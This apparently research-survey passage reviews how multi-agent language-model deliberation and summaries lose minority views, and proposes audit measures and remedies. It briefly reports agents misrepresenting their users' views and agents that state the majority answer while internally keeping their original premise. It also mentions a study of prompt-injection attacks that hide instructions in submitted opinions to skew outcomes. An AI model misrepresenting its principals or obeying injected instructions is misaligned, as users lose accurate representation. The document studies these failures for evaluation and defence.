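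To test how well the summaries represented minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented participants who said theirs did less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by 0.07 in their overall scores on the main test.

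The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. These scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Groups of opinions chosen at random differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so the gaps don't arise because the minority groups are smaller.

The two methods mostly identified different people, with an overlap of less than ten percent. One person who felt in the minority had written that more data on tariffs was needed, which many others also thought. Another person had the unusual opinion that tariffs help restart conversations about race, but didn't feel in the minority. Neither group corresponds exactly to people with minority values. People in the first group feel different, while those in the second have unusual reasons but may share the majority's priorities.

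The judge is another source of doubt. Its scores had a moderate correlation with human ratings, about 0.48, which was higher than that of any general-purpose model tested. It may detect common opinions in a summary more easily than rare ones, which would produce a gap even if the summary covered both. The control with random groups can't rule this out. Still, the gaps were in the same direction under two different definitions of a minority, so some real loss is likely. Participants in such a consultation also can't point out what the summary missed unless the organizers add a second round.

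### When agents deliberate for people

The protection that critiques offer depends on people reading the result. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website without that requirement. Each user has an agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent then joins deliberations by itself, writes an opinion for its user, and ranks the candidate statements. It can also propose statements. The site uses the Schulze method to choose the winning statement and updates the result whenever a ranking changes. At the time of the study, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

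Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone resembled each other more (average similarity 0.745) than opinions based on an interview about the topic (0.649). On this scale, 1 means the same direction in an embedding. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, produced opinions just as similar (0.747). Low and colleagues suggest that the model's prior may be replacing what the agent knows about its user.

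Only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and users chose when to give an opinion, so people with distinctive views may have been more willing to give one. But longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Similarly, Atif and colleagues found that many simulated personas failed to express their assigned values from the first conversation onward.

Users could edit or withdraw anything their agent had written, and a weekly email pointed them to an action by their agent that might misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, eight revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote. But if an agent misstates a minority view and its user never checks, the deliberation no longer includes that view. The process then resembles a debate between agents, even though each agent has a user.

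Some of the few corrections that users made softened claims that were too absolute, for example by changing "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a consideration that the agent had left out. The agents' instructions probably contributed to both problems, because they prohibited hedging and presenting both sides. Those rules would make it hard to represent a user who thinks the promise matters greatly but not absolutely.

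Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a statement, using the opinions from ten deliberations. Two language models judged which statements agents would recognize as their own. The site's own method did best on this measure, but its statements were vague about who should do what. The method that produced the most concrete proposals scored far lower with one judge and slightly lower with the other. A method that started from strongly held minority positions scored near the bottom, partly because the measure counts how many agents prefer a statement, so statements of widely shared views score higher.

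Agents can predict some of their users' views if they have enough data. In the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) trained models on the policy choices of volunteers during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted further choices better than a rule that assumed people always agree with their side's candidate. Such a rule would erase the views of minorities within a political camp. Gudiño-Rosero also studied attacks in which a participant tries to amplify one view or suppress another by hiding instructions to the model in an opinion.

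### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Neither the Habermolt study nor the citizens' assembly study followed a minority's priority into an actual policy decision, although Habermolt is a live service and the assembly had a representative sample. The assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that such assemblies usually include. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* lists as an open question whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. For instance, participants might exaggerate their critiques once they learned that critics gain influence over the revision. The proposal to merge statements in stages still needs testing in real settings.

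Polis and Remesh are older platforms that have had more public use. People submit short statements and rate those of others. Chooi and colleagues explain that both platforms can favor statements with high approval in every cluster of users, which keeps a large cluster from imposing a statement that a smaller one rejects. By the same logic, a statement that only the smaller cluster supports ranks low, so that cluster's distinctive priorities may be left out. A minority that the software doesn't identify as a cluster doesn't get this protection.

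The later essay cites a field study by Gelauff and colleagues in which participants on a Stanford platform rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one. These ratings are a good sign for the quality of the process, but they don't show whether the final text left out someone's view.

According to the lock-in hypothesis, everyday use of language models creates a slower loop, in which models learn beliefs from what people write, repeat them to users, and then learn from what those users write next. Over many cycles, and without any vote, common beliefs could become entrenched and rare ones could disappear.

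Several studies each cover one part of this loop. The Habermas Machine experiments show that people's positions can change after they read and criticize a model's statements. Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who had a model write much of their essay were more likely to end up with a neutral essay. The mathematical work on co-evolving preferences shows how an early advantage could become permanent if models then train on selected output. None of these studies follows the same people through several generations of models.

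Doing so would be difficult, because people's views also change for other reasons. Low and colleagues face this problem even on their own site. When a user edits an opinion, the software doesn't record whether the agent had misrepresented the user or the user had changed their mind. A change of mind could come from the group's statement, something the user read elsewhere, or the passage of time.

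## How to detect the loss of a minority position, and what prevents it

Suppose ten agents debate whether to sell a house. At first, seven advise selling and three advise keeping it. After the debate, an evaluator wants to know what happened to the value that the three prioritized. No single measure is enough, because each one misses a different kind of loss.

### Five measures of one debate

When seven of ten agents favor selling and three favor keeping, stance entropy is 0.61. It falls to zero if all ten end up in favor of selling. But if four agents switch from selling to keeping, the majority reverses and entropy is still 0.61. Entropy can therefore show that the agents' positions have become more uniform, but not which position most of them hold.

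The survival of each initial position is the number of agents that started with that answer and still give it. The survival of reasons is the number of the minority's reasons that still appear in the final answers, out of two if the three cited the promise to the father and the sister's wish that her brother keep it. The distance from the initial distribution is the share of agents that would have to switch to restore the original split. The distance from the model prior is the share that would have to switch to match the answers the model gives alone. If the model alone advises selling nine times in ten, the original split is 0.2 away from the prior.

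| Result of the debate | Stance entropy | Minority agents that kept their answer | Majority agents that kept theirs | Minority's reasons still stated | Distance from start | Distance from prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten favor selling but report the objection | 0 | 0 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Four agents switch to keeping | 0.61 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
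| Three agents from each side trade places | 0.61 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Nobody switches, but the three now cite rising house prices | 0.61 | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Entropy and the two distances show no change in the last two debates. In the first, three agents from each side switch sides, so the minority position survives even though every agent that first held it has given it up. This hardly matters if the agents are interchangeable copies, but if each agent represents a person, six people now have an agent that argues against them. In the second, the three minority agents keep their position but switch to citing house prices, and only the survival of reasons shows that their original reasons were lost.

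In the first debate, the group moved closer to the model prior, but majority domination would have had the same effect. More than one debate is needed to tell whether the prior or the majority caused the shift.

Evaluators sometimes measure the variety of agents' free text by its wording, which can mislead them. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three agents chat without a topic for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but their messages stayed close in meaning to their first ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 gave groups of Phi-4 agents a vocabulary about 36 times as large, but the average distance in meaning from their first messages fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

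Similarity scores from text embeddings need a suitable baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, compared with about 0.11 for responses to unrelated prompts. A report that defends the promise and one that attacks it might therefore score as very similar because both are about the house.

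### An audit in five steps

The measures become more informative when an evaluator plans the debates around them.

1. **Record independent answers first.** In the protocol of *Minority Sentinel*, every agent answers before it reads anyone else's response. In later rounds, it must also state whether it has changed its position and why. If the evaluator assigned the values, this is the time to check that the agents express them, since many of the personas in the study by Atif and colleagues never did.
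2. **Vary the starting split.** The evaluator runs the same case with seven agents against three, five against five, and three against seven.
3. **Add a condition without peers.** The agents answer equally often under the same instructions but don't see each other's answers. In Shu's panel, four fifths of the convergence occurred without peers.
4. **Keep the same cases throughout.** If software can't read an answer in round two, the case has to drop out of round one as well. The evaluator should also report how divided the dropped cases were.
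5. **Repeat every run.** If agents copied each other at random, a minority of three in ten would win 30 percent of debates. Five debates in a row would still end in favor of selling 17 percent of the time. For twenty in a row, the probability is below 0.1 percent.

The next table shows what each cause would produce on its own. The ratings in the last row are the weights agents give the promise. Agents that favor selling give it 20, and those that favor keeping give it 90.

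| Cause | Seven of ten start with "sell" | Three of ten start with "sell" | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority domination | Selling wins nearly every run | Keeping wins nearly every run | Little change |
| Chance | Selling wins about 70% of runs | Selling wins about 30% of runs | Little change |
| Model prior in favor of selling | Selling wins nearly every run | Selling wins nearly every run | Drift toward selling |
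| Averaging | Ratings settle at 41 | Ratings settle at 69 | Little change |

Real debates will usually show a mixture. For ratings, Yang's regression test estimates how much of the result comes from the starting opinions and how much from the prior. A lack of drift without peers doesn't fully rule out a leaning in the model, because in the naming games some leanings appeared only when agents interacted.

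Agents can also distort a position when they express or interpret it in messages. Akbar and colleagues ran groups whose beliefs about a fictional policy averaged 0.50 and whose members adjusted readily to what they heard. The groups reached consensus at 0.50 with GPT-5.4, 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, 0.15 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01 with Llama 4 Scout. The same program updated beliefs in all four groups, so the differences came from how the models expressed or interpreted them. The researchers could trace the error because the program logged what each speaker believed and what listeners took from the message. In an ordinary debate, observers could mistake such a shift for persuasion.

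### Reading what an agent doesn't state

Even a full record of answers can't show whether an agent that gave way still holds its earlier view internally. Ni and Zou looked for traces of that view inside the model. They used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", a model has to identify the country as Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions.

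The agent first answered alone, and only correct answers went on to the next stage. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the agent had to answer again. Just before the second answer, the researchers applied the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal numbers partway through its computation into words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the original premise, "Spain", was among the top 100 entries in a vocabulary of more than 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country. A score of 0 means that the original premise appeared no more often than the unrelated country.

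The table covers agents that gave in. In a second version of the test, the researchers hid the agent's first answer from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Trace of original premise | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace of original premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
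| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The agents could therefore state the majority's answer while still computing the premise behind their original answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, artificially strengthening the trace of that premise made the original answer the most likely next output in 41 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for an unrelated premise. The effect was smaller in Qwen3.6-27B and absent in the other two models.

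If agents silently keep a correct view, counting these hidden views might produce better group decisions. Ni and Zou tested this in free debates between three copies of a model. They used the candidate answer that the Jacobian lens ranked highest as each agent's hidden vote. After one round of debate, hidden votes were right less often than stated ones in all four models. For Qwen3.6-27B, 70 percent of hidden votes were right, compared with 78 percent of stated ones. In later rounds, that model's stated accuracy fell to 30 percent and then rose to 44 percent, while its hidden votes stayed at 66 to 69 percent. But most of the agents that abandoned a correct answer had switched to one that no peer had given, so conformity doesn't explain the drop.

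The study doesn't establish why hidden votes did no better, but it's possibly because an agent's own answer is harder to read than its premise. In an earlier test by Ni and Zou, a coordinator told agents which multiple-choice letter to state, and the readout never ranked the agent's own letter first in 1,000 cases. Missing traces are also hard to interpret. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular wrong premise, the trace of their original premise nearly vanished in three of the four models, although nobody had tried to persuade the agents.

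The method has a deeper problem when applied to values, because finding a trace of a value would show that the agent had considered it, not that the agent still endorsed it. An agent that had carefully weighed the promise and decided against it would presumably still represent the promise internally.

### Keeping the first answer in view

When a model's first answer was removed from the prompt, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89 percent of the time, up from 8 percent, and Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma also gave in more often. Keeping the first answer in the prompt is therefore an easy way to reduce conformity in these three models, but Llama gave in more often when its first answer was there.

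Anchoring in the sense of Friedkin and Johnsen is a stronger remedy, and it also prevents averaging from removing a position. The program of Akbar and colleagues gives each agent its own stubbornness setting. After complete conversations, the researchers could recover the ranking of these settings from the agents' behavior in all four models. However, anchoring leads to lasting disagreement and preserves mistaken beliefs as firmly as considered values. The groups that Wan and colleagues tested with stubborn prompts kept their positions but still lost most of the facts behind them.

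Smaller models may have little room between deadlock and surrender. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, built a system in which three agents argue for three policies and seven evaluators then rank them. Each evaluator has an assigned value, such as security or simplicity, and runs on a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Sela tried three ways of letting evaluators reconsider:

- Evaluators that read everyone's critiques fled to whichever option nobody had criticized.
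- When they read only critiques from an opposing perspective, a single relevant one could still overturn their position.
- When they reread only their own reasoning, none changed its vote in ten test runs.

Sela concludes that models of this size either keep a position entirely or give it up entirely. In the final design, the evaluators never see each other's output. This prevents them from conforming to each other, but also from correcting each other.

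### Different models

If one model's prior erases a minority value, a group of different models might keep it, provided that at least one of them leans toward it. However, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of models may not provide true diversity if their training overlaps. The study collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. The average similarity between two models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

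In the stricter comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues, between 20 and 32 percent of response pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. This weakens the evidence, but some excess similarity remains. Nobody has measured how similar people's responses to these requests would be. A model's metaphor about time is also weak evidence of how it would judge a promise.

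Sela's experiment tests values more directly. It measures agreement by first-choice concentration, which is 36 percent if four of the seven evaluators put the same option first, 57 percent if five do and 100 percent if all do. The table compares evaluators that all ran Mistral 7B with evaluators that each ran a different model.

| Policy question | Concentration, one model | Concentration, seven models | Winner, one model | Winner, seven models |
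|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | Intensive family support in 25 of 25 runs | Intensive family support in 32 of 35 |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | Public housing in 23 of 25 | Rent control in 15 of 35, public housing in 12, deregulation in 3, ties in 5 |

More evaluators dissented on child welfare, but the same option, intensive support, still nearly always won. It offered families more resources than the alternatives, so the agreement may have been reasonable. The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of using different models. Sela assigned each value to the model that used the most words typical of that value, and tested only one single-model group, so the choice of model for each value may account for part of the improvement.

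*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that mixed pairs of small models gave way to each other about as often as teams running a single model. On hard mathematics problems, a team of Qwen and Llama agents reached 33.7 percent accuracy after debate, compared with 58.8 percent for Qwen agents alone. A team of Llama and Ministral agents reached 62.0 percent, better than either model alone.

These results are compatible with Sela's because Sela's evaluators never read each other's answers. Mixing models addresses the model prior and can diversify first answers, but it doesn't make agents better at resisting their peers, and a weak model can drag the group into error. When Kong and colleagues had agents chat without a set topic, mixing model families didn't reliably widen the range of meaning. That range narrowed even when a single agent talked only to itself, so conformity can't fully explain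 the narrowing.

### Varied first answers and stated confidence

A group of agents that all run the same model can also start from more varied answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* describes a method that draws ten answers and picks five, with as many different answers among them as possible. With Qwen2.5-7B, the chance that at least one of the five was correct rose from 79 to 91 percent, and with Llama-3.1-8B from 74 to 90 percent.

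Suppose the model behind the agents advises keeping the house once in ten draws. Five ordinary draws include that answer 41 percent of the time, and ten draws 65 percent. The method therefore reduces the risk that chance or the model prior removes a position before the debate starts, but the paper proves that the method doesn't change how beliefs develop afterwards. The gains in accuracy were uneven. Qwen scored 83.6 percent on commonsense questions, compared with 80.8 for a plain majority vote, but its score on a broad test of academic knowledge fell from 76.4 to 74.3. In ordinary debates, the variety of first answers explained less than one percent of the differences in how much debate helped.

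Selecting for variety also protects rare mistakes as much as rare values. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for unusual ideas made the most common idea less dominant but did not clearly increase the number of distinct ideas. When Kong and colleagues trained a model with rewards for diverse output, separate conversations became less alike, but only because each one degenerated into its own repetitive and often nonsensical text.

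The second proposal in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* changes the debate itself by having agents state their confidence from 0 to 10 and learn to take account of each other's. Training rewards them for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. If more confident answers are more often correct, the expected belief in the correct answer rises from round to round. Combined with varied first answers, this raised accuracy on difficult science questions from 33.5 to 36.1 percent for Qwen and from 29.0 to 35.2 percent for Llama, again compared with a majority vote.

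Questions of values have no correct answer to train confidence against. Seven agents with a confidence of 4 would have a combined weight of 28, and three with a confidence of 9 would have 27. This could be fair if the number reflected how much each side had at stake, but language models tend to overstate their confidence, and a person whose agent took part would have an incentive to report 10. Weighting by confidence reduces the influence of a lukewarm majority, but it risks amplifying whoever is most certain.

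### Overturning the majority

*Minority Sentinel* changes the decision after the debate, not the debate itself. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated each of 1,754 questions for two rounds and were still split two to one on 686 of them. The lone agent was right in about a quarter of these cases (175).

The researchers trained a program to recognize such cases from 22 features of the debate, including how often agents changed their minds, whether the minority introduced new arguments, and how many agents endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplied some of the features by rating the arguments. For the program itself, the researchers used a set of simple decision trees instead of a language model, because a language model may share the debaters' blind spots.

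| Who decides | Correctly overturned | Wrongly overturned | Precision | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Minority Sentinel* | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.4 points |
| Minority always wins | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.2 points |

The arbiter saved more correct minority answers but overturned an even larger number of correct majority answers. This is a warning against letting a model settle moral disputes, where nobody could count its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues also found that model judges and reward models matched people's average ratings less well on responses that people disagreed about.

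*Minority Sentinel* is precise because it is cautious about overturning majorities, but that caution left 136 of the 175 correct minorities outvoted. The researchers chose the cutoff for each set of questions using the same predictions they used to report the results, so the program's accuracy on new questions may be lower. Performance also varied by subject. In school mathematics, all 11 reversals were right. On commonsense questions, the minority was right in 54 of 115 split cases, but the program overturned only five majorities, three of them correctly. If it struggles when several answers seem plausible, moral questions are likely to be even harder, and they have no answer key to train it on.

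A designer could reward good reasoning instead of correct answers. Sela had Claude Sonnet 4 score how well each evaluator's reasoning followed from its assigned value, without showing it the evaluator's vote, and weighted the rankings by these scores. On child welfare, this reduced concentration from 46.1 to 40.8 percent, because some evaluators in the majority had reasoned poorly. On housing, it rose from 22.9 to 26.6 percent. The two values with the highest scores, efficiency and risk tolerance, both tended to favor deregulation, and the weights changed the overall winner in 19 of 35 runs.

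The scores may partly reflect which models Sela assigned to which values. A minority whose agent runs on a weaker model would lose influence for that reason alone. Sela recommends reporting the results with and without the weights, which at least shows readers how much the weights change the results.

### Reporting more than one answer

A system also doesn't have to pick a single winner. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three agents give a probability for every option on a multiple-choice test, then averaged the three probabilities for each option. They used questions with known answers to set a cutoff so that the options above it include the correct one at least 95 percent of the time. If exactly one option passes, the system acts on it, and if several pass, a person chooses among them.

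The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and 24 percent of these ended in unanimous error. Including questions on which the agents had agreed from the start, there were 586 unanimous errors. The method kept more than one option open in 82 percent of these errors, but also in 32 percent of the cases where the agents had unanimously agreed on the right answer. It would have sent about 94 percent of law questions to a person. A simpler rule, which sends a question to a person whenever the top probability is below 95 percent, caught 79 percent of the unanimous errors with slightly fewer false alarms.

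For the house, no list of known answers could be used to set the cutoff, so the 95 percent guarantee would not apply. The system could still report both positions, but someone would have to choose how much support a position needs to be included. A cutoff of 20 percent would include the three agents' answer, while a cutoff of 40 percent would exclude it.

Another way to report several answers is to run the same debate many times and publish how often each answer won. If chance decides each debate, these frequencies would preserve the division that any single debate erases. This requires much more computation than one debate, and it wouldn't help if the model's prior led every run to the same answer.

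With a record of dissent, a group still makes one decision but attaches the objections to it. At the end of the stakeholder debates in *Narration-of-Thought*, a moderator merged the changes agents had requested into one proposal, which they could only accept or reject. All agents agreed in 78 of 82 debates (95 percent), up from 6 percent with a fixed list of actions. Since the rate of agreement depends heavily on which answers agents are allowed to give, a later reader learns more from the names and reasons of those who refused.

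A person still has to read these reports and decide whether to sell the house, and that person may discard the minority position as easily as a majority vote would. The reports can also make a plain mistake look like a respectable alternative.

### Who decides which minorities count

Every remedy needs a rule about which positions to protect, and designers sometimes set that rule by accident. Sela defined six values, and the program assigned each of the seven evaluators the value set highest in its profile. One evaluator had equal settings for risk tolerance and creativity, and the order in which the code listed them broke the tie in favor of risk tolerance. As a result, creativity had no evaluator, while security had three. A measure that starts with the first recorded answers would not detect this loss.

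Adaptive weighting in training requires developers to name the groups in advance, and people outside those groups get no extra weight. The proportional veto core needs no list because any coalition can block statements in proportion to its size, but very small groups get little power however much they have at stake. Developers also can't reliably identify minorities by asking people whether they belong to one. In the study of opinion summaries, those who felt in the minority and those with unusual opinions were mostly different people.

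A designer also has to separate values from the factual beliefs that support them. The three agents' texts may combine the promise with a mistaken belief that the treatment rarely works, and a model that removes the mistake could drop the promise too. The man and his sister can judge better than a developer which reason matters, but only if the record still contains both.
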